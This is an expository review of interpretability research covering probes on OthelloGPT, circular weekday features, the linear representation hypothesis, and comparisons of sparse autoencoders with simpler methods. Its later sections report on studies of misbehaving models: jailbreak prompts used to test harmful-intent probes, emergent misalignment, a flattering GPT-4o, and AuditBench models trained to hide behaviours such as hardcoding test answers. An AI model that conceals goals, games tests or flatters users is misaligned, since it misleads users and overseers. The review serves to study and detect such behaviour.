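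Li and colleagues tested whether the network represented the board by training probes to predict from its activation vectors whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes got more than 20 per cent of squares wrong at every layer, only slightly better than the same probes on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes with one hidden layer had an error rate as low as 1.7 per cent. The researchers then adjusted the activations until a nonlinear probe's output matched a different board, and the network switched to moves legal on that board. The network evidently used a representation of the board that did not seem to be linear.

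In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) changed the probe labels to show whether each disc belonged to the player about to move. This distinction is useful because OthelloGPT predicts moves for both players, who follow the same rules. With these labels, the best accuracy of a linear probe rose from 75 per cent to 99.6 per cent.

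The first kind of probe failed because it can't recover a disc's colour from a direction that tracks whose disc it is. Suppose the direction's value is +1 when a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 when it belongs to the opponent. A black disc then gives +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's, and a white disc gives the reverse, so both colours average 0 over the game. A second direction for whose turn it is doesn't help, because colour depends on the product of the two values and a linear probe can only add them. A nonlinear probe can combine them correctly, and in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda suspects that the original nonlinear probe worked this way.

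If researchers may redefine a feature whenever a linear probe fails, no probe result can count against the hypothesis. Nanda and colleagues raise this problem themselves with an example from physics. A neuron whose activation is the square of the distance between two objects would represent distance nonlinearly but squared distance linearly, and Newton's law of gravity uses squared distance.

The new definition led to further predictions about OthelloGPT that could have proved false. If "mine" is a direction the network uses, adding it to the residual stream should change the predicted moves. After this intervention, the network's predictions averaged 0.10 errors per position when measured against the altered board, compared with 2.72 with no intervention and 0.12 with the original nonlinear method. Some attention heads also attended only to one player's moves, alternating from turn to turn,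 which is consistent with the network tracking the board relative to the current player.

A redefinition is much easier to trust when someone predicted it beforehand and it explains why the old probe failed. Nanda reports that Olah had predicted that the nonlinear probe was computing colour from something linear, while Martin Wattenberg, an author of both papers, had expected a truly nonlinear representation. Nanda found the new feature by studying a neuron that responded to opposite colours on odd and even moves, rather than by trying definitions until one fitted.

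### Weekdays in a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched for features that need more than one dimension. They grouped similar directions from SAE dictionaries and examined the activations reconstructed from each group. In GPT-2, the reconstructions from one group formed a circle with the days of the week in calendar order. Other groups showed the same pattern for the months and for the years of the twentieth century.

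A point on a circle has two coordinates, and each can be called a feature, so a circle alone is not a counterexample to linear features. Engels and colleagues therefore set a stricter test. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of the axes splits it into parts that vary independently or parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude are roughly independent, so a map position splits into two features. Dog breeds split because a dog is usually only one breed. The coordinates of a point on a circle depend on each other, so if the radius is 1 and the first coordinate is 1, the second must be 0. Real data never meets the definition exactly, so the team scored 1,000 groups by how closely they met it, and the weekdays ranked 9th.

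Their causal test used prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of the 49 weekday questions correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. The researchers found the plane of the circle with a linear probe, moved the point for one day to the position of another, and replaced the rest of the activation vector with its average over all the prompts. In early layers this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the other day's whole activation vector, so these models use that plane to identify the day. GPT-2 also has the circle but got only 8 questions right.

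They also reported that "very early" on a day moved the point towards the day before and "very late" moved it towards the day after, as if time ran continuously around the circle. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) retested this in *Spokes, not a Ring*, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B. Clock times shifted the point by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted it about as far. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the hour that the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, whereas an equally large step out of the plane changed it by one to two hours. When they moved the activation steadily around the circle at an early layer, the output changed little near each day and switched rapidly in between.

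Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle, which weakens the weekdays as a counterexample to the strong form. Seven mutually exclusive states, each with its own direction, look a lot like seven ordinary features packed into a plane, as five were in the pentagon. Gupta and colleagues also found that as a prompt became more ambiguous between two days, the activation moved inwards along one day's spoke, which is what would happen if a one-dimensional feature were getting weaker.

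Packing doesn't explain the calendar order, but correlations in the training text might. Gupta and colleagues cite work showing that such correlations can produce circular arrangements, and evidence that a model can arrange a cyclic concept in a circle without using the circle for its calculations. The swaps by Engels and colleagues are compatible with that evidence, because they show where the model reads the day but not how it adds two to it. Weekdays are also an unusually easy case for the sceptics because there are only seven, so a continuous quantity such as colour would be a better test.

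### Spirals, onions and wider definitions of linear

Numbers are harder to treat as a handful of states. Lee and colleagues list work by Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), who found that GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B place the numbers in addition problems along a spiral. In a simplified version, the number n sits at

(n, cos(2πn/10), sin(2πn/10)).

The first coordinate gives the number's size, which is its height on the spiral, and the other two give its last digit, which is its angle. So 37 is directly above 27, while 28 is only slightly higher than 27 but at a different angle. Kantamneni and Tegmark's interventions indicated that the models use this spiral when they add.

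Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) found a layered code in gated recurrent networks, an older design that carries a single running vector through a sequence. They trained the networks to repeat a list of tokens, and the smallest ones marked a token's place in the list by the size of its contribution to the vector, much as the single number 7.3 can store the digits 7 and 3. Both digits lie on the same line, so reading the 3 requires identifying the 7 and subtracting it first. Researchers call this an onion code because the layers have to come off in order. Csordás and colleagues could change individual tokens by learning the scale that belonged to each place, which supports the claim that the networks used the code. Larger networks learned linear representations instead.

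Defenders of the linear hypothesis can accommodate the circle and the spiral by widening the definition of "linear". The plane containing the circle and the three-dimensional space containing the spiral are both linear subspaces of the full activation space. Engels and colleagues accept this sense of the word and propose that an activation vector is a sum of many sparse features, each irreducible and occupying its own small subspace, nearly perpendicular to the others.

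The wider definition predicts less. If a feature is a single direction, one dot product gives its strength, a vector twice as long means twice as much of it, and the midpoint between two values is an intermediate value. None of this has to hold inside a plane. For example, the midpoint between two opposite points on a circle is the centre, which represents no value. The wider definition also sets no limit on the size of the subspace, and the whole activation space is itself a linear subspace that contains every conceivable feature. Engels and colleagues propose a version that could still be proved wrong, because it requires the subspaces to be small, irreducible and separate. It would fail for the onion code, where different tokens share the same directions. That code refutes the strong form for at least some small recurrent networks, but this doesn't show that large transformers use onion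 codes, especially as the larger recurrent networks didn't.

Engels and colleagues didn't find many other interpretable examples, and they couldn't tell whether few exist or their method misses them.

### Frequent facts and rare ones

Another approach is to ask when linear structure appears. Merullo and colleagues (2025), as Lee and colleagues describe their work, studied facts made up of a subject, a relation and an object, such as France, capital and Paris. A relation is linear in their sense if a single matrix W and offset b work for all its subjects:

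activation for the object = W × (activation for the subject) + b.

In GPT-J and OLMo 7B, a linear map from the subject's activation in a middle layer to the object's in the last layer tended to exist when the two often appeared together in the training data, as countries and capitals do. It tended not to exist for rarer pairs, such as companies and their chief executives. Earlier work had found the same contrast between relations that a model had learned equally well, so a failure to learn the rarer facts doesn't fully explain it.

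This is more useful than another example or counterexample because it lets researchers predict from word counts where a linear method will fail. It is only a correlation so far, and Lee and colleagues regard the cause as an open problem. If it holds up, it is a problem for auditors, who often look for things that are rare in training data.

The mathematical arguments for linearity are also inconclusive. Lee and colleagues note that the main proofs concern only a model's last layer, just before it chooses a token. In experiments, the clearest linear features usually appear in the middle layers, and the nonlinear features in their survey came most often from the last layer. So even where linear tools work well, the available theory may not explain why.

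### One claim at a time

Lee and colleagues propose to replace the general hypothesis with claims small enough to be wrong. Naming the model, layer, feature and data is only the start. Each claim also has to say how to score errors and how much error, ε, is acceptable. The feature is linearly represented at that layer if some matrix W and offset b satisfy

average error of (W × activation + b) ≤ ε.

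Representation formation concerns only what a linear probe can read. Representation use is a separate claim, which requires that changing the representation changes the model's output in the way the feature's meaning implies.

In OthelloGPT, much depends on the choice of layer, data and error tolerance ε. For example, the layer could be layer 4, the data could be random legal games, and ε could be 0.02, which allows a probe to get up to 2 per cent of squares wrong.

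- "Mine, yours or empty" passes, because the probe's error is 0.01.
- "Black, white or empty" fails, with an error of 0.25.
- "Mine, yours or empty" fails at layer 0, where the error is 0.09.
- "Black, white or empty" should pass at layer 4 if the data contain only odd-numbered moves. Black is then the player to move, so black means mine, and Nanda found that linear probes trained this way were nearly perfect.

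The evidence that the model uses the probe's directions is that errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10 when Nanda and colleagues added them. They did this at every layer and found that changing too few layers didn't work well, so the result supports a claim about a run of layers and not about layer 4 alone. Results also differ between models. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that linear probes could read the board in a one-layer OthelloGPT, but that interventions on this representation did not change its choice of moves accordingly. The one-layer network therefore forms the representation without using it to choose moves. In a four-layer version, the interventions did change the moves accordingly.

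This improves on "networks represent features as directions", which nobody could test as it stood, but each test supports only a very local conclusion. People who build general tools want to know about features that nobody has named yet, in models that nobody has trained yet, and no number of local results can guarantee what those will be like. Lee and colleagues contrast this with physics, where researchers don't have to deal with a new universe every few months.

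### Stored linearly but not readable linearly

The definition of formation also leaves out the distinction that Garg and colleagues draw between storing features along directions and reading them with dot products. A layer can store features linearly even if no linear probe can read them, and such features would fail Lee and colleagues' test.

The reason is interference, which can add up as more features become active. If k features are active, each at a strength of at most 1, and any two directions overlap by less than μ, the total error in a reading stays below k × μ. To keep it under ε, the overlap must be below ε/k. The number of dimensions needed to fit m directions with overlap below μ grows as log(m)/μ², and substituting ε/k for μ gives

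dimensions needed ∝ k² log(m) / ε².

Garg and colleagues prove that no choice of directions does much better if the probes have to work for every combination of k features. Giving each probe a threshold and a nonlinear function doesn't help much, so an SAE's one-step encoder has the same limit.

Vompa (2026) argues in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* that k² is too pessimistic for ordinary inputs. In a layer 4,096 numbers wide, two random directions typically overlap by about 0.016. If 100 other features are active at full strength and their contributions all have the same sign, the error is about 1.6, larger than the signal. If the signs are random, most of the contributions cancel and the typical error is about 0.16. Vompa proves that, for randomly placed directions, a width proportional to k log(m) is enough to read any given set of active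 features with high probability.

Vompa acknowledges that real features aren't placed at random. "Christmas" and "December" often appear together and may have similar directions, so that interference between them usually does no harm. It becomes a problem when one appears without the other, as in "Christmas in July". Linear reading may therefore work well on average but fail on the unusual inputs that matter to safety researchers.

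A model may also be able to use features that linear probes miss. For example, it could read the strongest feature, subtract its contribution and read again. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can carry out iterative procedures of this general kind, though this doesn't show that trained language models do. A failed linear probe is much weaker evidence against linear storage than against linear reading.

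### Behaviour without a feature behind it

The division into a strong and a weak form comes from Lewis Smith, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind. In 2024 Smith accepted that networks represent many things as directions, but argued against the further idea that a long enough list of directions, each with a readable meaning, would completely describe a network.

Smith's main argument borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's notion of tacit representation. A system represents a rule explicitly if some part of it stands for the rule, as a line of code or a cell in a spreadsheet might. It represents the rule tacitly if it behaves according to the rule but has no such part. Smith's example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and other board games. AlphaZero may prefer one move to another because a search through many continuations found better results for that move, but there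 may be no part of the program that represents this reason.

Smith adds that some tacit representation is unavoidable. If a network could follow a rule only by consulting an internal statement of it, something would have to interpret that statement, and the interpreter would need rules of its own. To avoid an infinite regress, some machinery must follow rules without consulting a statement of them. He also thinks goals may be tacit. Many animals behave as though they were maximizing their number of descendants, but they don't need to represent that aim internally. Similarly, an auditor who searched for a "deceive the user" direction could miss deception that arises from many small tendencies.

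A list of board features may not fully explain how OthelloGPT chooses its moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, late in the game, all the legal moves often appear at an earlier layer than the complete board. They suspect that simpler circuits, which don't need the whole board, take over when few squares are empty.

A defender of the strong form can accept all this by arguing that a rule with no explicit representation isn't a feature, so every feature could still be a direction. But a catalogue of features would then leave out such rules, and the prospect of a complete catalogue was the main practical reason to care whether the strong form is true.

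Smith originally said only that this picture could be wrong. He later wrote, reviewing his argument, that he should have simply called the picture wrong. He now thinks the regress probably always ruled out versions in which every direction has a single readable meaning. He finds it more defensible that directions are a network's main internal format, whether or not people can read them, but he is sceptical of that too.

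### Which assumption to blame

Scientists can nearly always protect a favoured hypothesis from a bad result, because a hypothesis yields predictions only when combined with auxiliary assumptions, such as how the instruments work or what the starting conditions were. A failed prediction shows that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but not which. Philosophers call this the Duhem-Quine problem, after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine.

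Astronomy has two classic examples of trying to save a theory by changing another assumption. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's theory of gravity and gave up the assumption that they knew all the planets. They calculated where another planet would have to be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to that position. When Mercury strayed too, some astronomers again kept Newton's theory and proposed a planet called Vulcan. Nobody ever found it, and Einstein's theory of gravity later explained the orbit without it. Both proposals were reasonable to try because astronomers could work out where to look for the missing planet. The search for "mine" and "yours" succeeded, as the search for Neptune had.

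If a linear probe fails, the feature may be nonlinear, but the researcher may also have chosen the wrong feature or layer, or there may be too much interference for a dot product. The best response is to test these other explanations separately. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, did some of this for 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat, some of which respond to steering much more reliably than others. To see whether the prompts used to create the vectors could explain the difference, Braun compared seven kinds of prompt. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions, but they worked about equally well overall and tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours, which makes the prompts a less likely explanation.

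Steering was also less reliable when examples with and without the behaviour were poorly separated along the vector. Braun concludes that a single direction approximates some behaviours poorly. This is plausible, but poor separation could also mean that the model has no unified representation of the behaviour.

It would help if researchers said beforehand which results they would accept as failures. These would be reasonable choices:

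- For the claim that a model represents a named feature linearly at some layer, the best linear probe exceeds an error limit that the researchers fixed in advance, on data they also chose in advance.
- For the claim that the model uses that representation, moving the activation along the feature's direction affects the relevant output no more than a random step of the same size.
- For linear storage, the activation vector for an input with two features differs substantially from the sum of their separate contributions, even after allowing for everything else in the input.
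- For the strong form with single directions, a continuous feature fills a curve, and steps along the curve produce the intermediate values in the model's output while steps along any straight line do not. The onion code already counts against this form in small recurrent networks.
- For the multidimensional version, a large transformer keeps unrelated features in the same small subspace and later layers still tell them apart, as in the onion code.
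- For the weak form, no single failure is enough. It would take a broad pattern, across many models, in which the directions that probes find have no effect on behaviour, and OthelloGPT is already a clear exception to any such pattern.

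## Sparse autoencoders compared with simpler methods

Researchers can't check an SAE's dictionary against a language model's true features, because nobody has a list of them. They can still test the SAE on a practical task, such as detecting harmful requests, and compare it with simpler methods on the same task. The first large comparisons appeared in early 2025, after SAEs had dominated the field for more than a year.

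### How the dictionaries grew

Two groups published SAEs for language models in autumn 2023. One, at Anthropic, worked on the small one-layer model whose median neuron had scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and found that the median SAE latent scored 12. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) gives "Arabic text" and citations in scientific papers as examples of what the early latents detected.

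In May 2024 Anthropic reported SAEs with up to 34 million latents for Claude 3 Sonnet, and the Golden Gate Bridge latent came from this work. Google DeepMind followed that summer with Gemma Scope, a free suite of SAEs for its open Gemma 2 models. Training the suite took more than a fifth of the computation OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Other researchers could now study SAEs without training their own, and the website Neuronpedia supplied automatically written labels for many of the latents.

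*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) lists eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Researchers had mostly judged such designs by indirect measures, such as how accurately they rebuilt activation vectors. Scores on these measures had improved, but it was not clear that the designs had become more useful. When Kantamneni and colleagues used all eight for probing, the newer designs did slightly better, though not by a statistically significant margin.

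### Harmful requests in new disguises

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind carried out the best-known comparison in 2025. Seven of the eight authors had helped build Gemma Scope, so they had good reason to hope SAEs would do well. They reasoned that SAEs should already make something new possible if they were ever going to help with ambitious goals such as detecting deception.

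They chose to detect prompts in which a user wants help with something harmful, and expected SAEs to have an advantage on unfamiliar prompts. An ordinary linear probe uses every number in the activation vector, so it can learn accidental patterns in its training examples. A probe limited to a few SAE latents is less likely to do so, provided those latents represent real concepts such as danger or violence.

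The training set had about 4,000 prompts. Some harmful prompts used one of four jailbreaks (wordings that get past a model's safety training), such as an instruction to play a character. Some harmless prompts contained alarming text but asked for something innocent, such as a word count. A separate set of 3,850 prompts from other sources tested how well the probes worked on prompts unlike the training data. It used two new jailbreaks and new innocent requests, such as repeating the text in capitals.

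The team scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A linear probe on one layer of Gemma 2 9B scored 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. No single latent could fully separate even the training examples. Probes with about 20 latents could, and they did well on new prompts of the same kind, but they were distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. The team had predicted the opposite. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

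In a follow-up experiment, the team trained ordinary linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activation vectors. This lowered the score by only 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. These probes had no limit on the number of latents, so the SAE must have lost some of the information that a probe needs on unfamiliar prompts.

The rest of the gap has several possible explanations. The model may not represent harmful intent as a combination of a few simple concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would need many latents to express it. The dictionary may miss some of the relevant concepts or capture them imprecisely. It may also contain latents for accidental patterns, which a sparse probe can pick up as easily as a dense one.

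The comparison was unfair to SAEs in one respect. In an early version of the training data, only the harmless prompts included questions, and the team noticed because an SAE latent for question marks separated the two classes so well. They corrected the data, so the linear probe benefited from a discovery made with the SAE.

The team concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform the field, which had probably over-invested in them. They gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority but kept SAEs as one of their tools. They wrote that their own probing results would not have justified this decision on their own, but that other groups were getting similar results on other tasks.

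### A hundred and thirteen more tasks

Kantamneni and colleagues, who include two members of the DeepMind team, tested whether the result held more widely. They collected 113 datasets that each pose a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether one sentence follows from another. To build an SAE probe, they found the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes and fitted a linear classifier to them. They compared these probes with five baselines that used the original activation vectors: an ordinary linear probe, a linear probe on a compressed version of the vector, a nearest-neighbour method, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

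With 113 datasets, some SAE probes will beat the other methods by luck. The researchers therefore chose the method for each dataset by its score on a validation set, as a practitioner would have to before seeing the test data. They did this with and without SAE probes among the options and compared the test scores. With plenty of balanced data, this procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the datasets, and including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score.

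They had not expected SAEs to help under such easy conditions, so they made the tasks harder in four ways:

- Scarce data, with as few as 2 training examples.
- Unbalanced classes, with between 5 and 95 per cent of examples positive.
- Wrong labels, with up to half of them flipped.
- Changed inputs, on eight datasets whose test examples differed from the training examples, for instance in language.

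In the last two cases the validation set would have been misleading, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with the ordinary linear probe. SAE probes brought no meaningful improvement in any of the four cases, and they often did worse with changed inputs.

One latent seemed to stand for the phrase "living room". It scored 0.99 on English prompts but only 0.64 on French translations, because it didn't respond to the French phrase. Its automatic label described it as detecting mentions of living rooms, which would have misled anyone who relied on the label.

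Several early successes for SAEs disappeared when the researchers improved the baseline. Letting SAE probes use every token of a prompt instead of only the last raised the share of datasets on which SAEs won from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent, but the share fell to 8.7 per cent when the baseline could also use every token. Kantamneni and Engels write in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that this happened repeatedly and was discouraging because they had wanted SAEs to win. According to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), the test suite SAEBench has since added a version of their probing test.

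A reader of *Takeaways* objected that even an ideal SAE might do worse than the baselines. The researchers ran every task on the layer where the baselines did best on average. If the model has no feature for the answer at that layer, a perfect dictionary won't contain one either, but an unrestricted probe can still combine many weak clues. Another participant agreed that this could favour the baselines but doubted that it made a big difference. The paper acknowledges that even a model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage. The results are therefore better evidence about whether to use SAEs for probing than about whether their dictionaries are correct.

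### Steering towards a concept

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested steering as well as detection. For each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models, they drew 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope latents, so every concept came with a latent that supposedly represented it. The other methods learned each concept from 144 example texts, half of which contained it.

To score steering, a language model rated each response from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, whether it followed the user's instruction and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

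score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency).

The score is zero if any rating is zero. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) used the same scoring and gives the example of a model steered with an "alcohol" latent. When asked how to say "good evening" in French, the model produced "Bonsoir" followed by a warning against excessive drinking. This response was rated 2 for concept, 2 for instruction and 1 for fluency, so its score was 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5.

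These are some of Wu and colleagues' average results. LoRA is a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the model's weights. Difference in means takes the average activation vector when the concept is present and subtracts the average when it is absent.

| Method | Detection (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
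| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen using the example texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

Most of the SAE's deficit in detection disappeared when the researchers chose the latent using the example texts instead of its label. The dictionary usually contained a suitable latent, but choosing by label led the researchers to the wrong one. A method that only counts words did about as well, so the detection task can't have required much insight into the model.

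Choosing better detectors did not improve steering. The linear probe, one of the best detectors, steered worse than the SAE. This fits Garg and colleagues' distinction between directions for reading a feature and directions for writing it.

Wu and colleagues partly blamed Neuronpedia's labels, which describe only what activates a latent. A latent can respond to a concept in the input without promoting it in the output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) found in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that few latents do both. When they kept only latents with a strong effect on the output, the SAE steered better at one layer of Gemma 2 9B than any other method that edits activations. At another layer, it reached 90.7 per cent of the best such method's score. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) improved on this in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* by selecting latents according to how much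 they changed the model's confidence in its next token.

Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the labels too, in what they call a partial rebuttal of AxBench. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball". For each latent and tag, they measured how well the latent's activity in a post predicted the tag. They discarded rare tags and latents with little effect on the output, and kept the 50 best matches. Steering Gemma 2 9B with the chosen latents scored lower than prompting, but on several forums it scored about the same as LoRA did in AxBench and far higher than SAEs did there.

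Wu and colleagues took labels at random and tested whether each latent has the effect its label describes, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen searched about 131,000 latents for those that best fit a tag and tested how well these steer. Jørgensen and Hansen showed that some latents steer well, but there may be no such latent for the particular concept someone wants to steer towards. Their method also needs labelled data, which SAEs were supposed to make unnecessary.

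Jørgensen and Hansen also suggest that AxBench used one steering strength for all latents, whereas they tuned the strength for each. But Wu and colleagues report choosing the strength separately for each AxBench concept. When Jørgensen and Hansen steered with 100 random latents and the original Neuronpedia labels, their results were similar to AxBench's. The different results are therefore more likely to come from the choice of latents and labels than from tuning.

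Both papers find that prompting steers best, and Jørgensen and Hansen regard steering with latents as a kind of controlled damage that is more useful in research than in production. It is still unclear whether SAEs can match fine-tuning, because LoRA was scored on AxBench's concepts and nobody has rerun it on the new ones. The new concepts may be easier, since prompting also scored higher on them. Jørgensen and Hansen's method failed on Llama-3.1-8B, the only other model they tried.

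### Why the results say little about linearity

Most of the methods that beat SAEs at detection, including linear probes and difference in means, are also linear. DeepMind's probe detected harmful intent almost perfectly along one direction, even under jailbreaks absent from its training data. If anything, this supports the weak form of the linear representation hypothesis, but only to a limited extent, because a probe's accuracy doesn't show that the model uses that direction.

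The results provide even less evidence about superposition, because linear probes can work without it. Prompting's success at steering isn't evidence about either hypothesis, since developers train models to follow instructions and models could do so with any internal format.

The results count against the expectation that a few latents from a current SAE will capture the concepts people care about. The SAE could have found the wrong directions, or it could have found exactly the right ones while people's concepts are mixtures of many of the model's concepts. In the second case, the SAE would be correct but still inconvenient for anyone who wants to detect harmful intent.

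### Searching without labels

In all these comparisons, the researcher starts with a concept and uses the tool to detect or promote it. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are better suited to finding concepts the researcher hasn't already chosen. An auditor can't collect labelled examples of a problem that nobody has thought of, and so can't train a probe on them. An SAE provides a long list of candidate concepts, and the auditor can look for those that are active when a model misbehaves.

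Latents don't have to be reliable to be useful for generating hypotheses. Peng and colleagues describe a study of what makes people click on news headlines. The researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of texts, picked the latents that predicted clicks and turned them into hypotheses in plain English. More of these hypotheses were statistically significant than those from topic models or from prompting a language model, and raters found them more helpful. Researchers can then check each hypothesis directly against the headlines, without the latent. The "living room" latent would be a poor detector in France, but it could still lead researchers to the hypothesis that living rooms matter.

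Some of the best evidence for this use comes from OpenAI's work on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad advice makes a model misbehave much more broadly. OpenAI used an SAE to search GPT-4o's activations and found a latent for a "misaligned persona". *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* also examines latents that weakened after the bad-advice training. Several represented a helpful assistant, and steering experiments linked them to good behaviour.

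Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, applied a more targeted method to two misbehaving models at OpenAI. One gave bad health information and had become broadly misaligned, and the other sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't. They typically use an SAE with 2 million latents, too many to test one by one, so they estimated each latent's contribution to a response with a shortcut:

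contribution ≈ −(g·d) × ((a − ā)·d).

Here d is the latent's direction, a is the activation vector and ā is its average over many prompts. The vector g is the rate at which the loss on the response changes with the activation, and a lower loss means the model gives the response a higher probability. If the loss falls by 0.1 for each unit along d, and the activation is 3 units further along d than average, the estimated contribution is 0.3. The researchers calculated this for bad and good responses to the same prompt, took the difference and averaged it over many pairs. They then steered with the top 100 latents to check which ones changed the behaviour.

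The same latent ranked first for both models. It is associated with words such as "outrage" and "screaming", and steering with it produced provocative, aggressive text. It also induced both problems more strongly than any other latent they tested, increasing misalignment by 53 per cent and undesirable validation by 40 per cent. The researchers hadn't expected the two problems to share a cause, and a probe for either one would not have shown a link between them. But they compared the method only with another way of choosing latents and with random latents, so it is unclear whether a search without an SAE would have found the same direction.

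They also knew beforehand that both models misbehaved. Explaining a known problem is valuable but easier than discovering one. Potts, a co-author of AxBench who supports interpretability research, wrote in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) that he could not yet point to a success story for interpretability in AI safety. He gave the example of a version of GPT-4o that flattered users excessively. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt, apparently without using information about the model's internals.

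*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) directly tested how well different tools help an investigator discover hidden behaviours. The researchers built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained the models not to admit to them. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses each time. With ordinary conversation alone, it identified the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool, which uses a second model to write many passages for the target model to continue, raised this to 58.0 per cent. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model.

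Peng and colleagues' distinction can't explain this result, because the agent did not know what it was looking for. SAEs did help with one group of models, which were sceptical of AI regulation. The agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs without the SAE and in 8 of 16 with it, after latents about regulation and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. Three other tools did better, with 14 or 15 successes. Two only generate text. The third, an activation oracle, is a language model that describes activation vectors in words.

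Some of the failures came from the agent. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the answers to the test cases. The SAE gave the agent a good clue, a latent for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about coding. A more capable agent or a human expert might have followed it up. However, the researchers had created the behaviours by narrow training, which earlier work suggests leaves unusually readable traces inside a model. Problems that arise in ordinary training could therefore be harder for an SAE to reveal.

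## Testing methods where the right answer is known

Practical tasks can show that an SAE is less useful than a linear probe, but not whether its dictionary is right. Researchers can test a method more directly by applying it to a system they already understand. If the method produces wrong or empty results there, they have little reason to trust it elsewhere.

### Neuroscience methods on a video-game chip

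In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested the standard methods of neuroscience on a processor whose wiring was already known. Many neuroscientists hoped that much larger datasets would reveal how the brain processes information, but they had no independent way to check their results. The processor was the MOS 6502, used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team had photographed the chip through a microscope and worked out its wiring, so Jonas and Kording could simulate it and record 3,510 transistors while it started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They treated the games as three behaviours, and each transistor's switch from off to on as a neuron's spike.

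Engineers understand this chip completely. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out on numbers in small storage locations called registers, and repeats. A method that works should recover at least part of that description.

Neuroscientists often infer what a part of the brain does from what an animal can't do without it. Jonas and Kording imitated these lesion studies by jamming one transistor at a time in the "on" state and checking whether the chip still drew the first frame of each game. They found 1,560 transistors that each stopped all three games when jammed, 200 that stopped two, and 186 that stopped only one. No transistor is specific to a game, because each belongs to a simple circuit, such as one that adds two digits, that any program can use. But the usual reasoning would classify some of the 186 as Donkey Kong transistors. A different set of games would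 probably have produced a different list.

Tuning curves were just as misleading. They show how a neuron's firing rate varies with some property of what an animal sees. For the chip, Jonas and Kording plotted each transistor's switching rate against the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned, as a neuron might be. But Jonas and Kording knew from the chip's design that the tuned transistors they plotted had no direct connection with pixel brightness. They suspect that the tuning came from differences between stages of a game, which would change both the picture and the computation.

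The analysis most like an SAE was non-negative matrix factorization, which describes the activity of all the transistors as a sum of a few patterns that grow and fade over time. Jonas and Kording set the number of patterns to six by hand because that gave the most interpretable results, and compared the patterns with 25 known signals in the chip. One pattern followed the chip's clock and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These matches were correct, unlike the identification of "Donkey Kong transistors", but they reveal very little about how the chip adds numbers or carries out an instruction. An SAE latent that matches a real concept could likewise reveal very little about how a model computes its output.

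One objection is that a chip is not a brain. Jonas and Kording accept that neurons are noisier than transistors, have far more inputs and are the product of evolution. They reply that many of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse, since it has one type of transistor, behaves predictably and allows any experiment. This is convincing for noise and complexity but less so for specialization, because they concede that a large mammal's brain has much more specialized parts. Donkey Kong and Pitfall differ mostly in the program in memory, so researchers could learn little about either game by damaging a general-purpose chip, though they could learn more from damage to an organ whose regions have different jobs.

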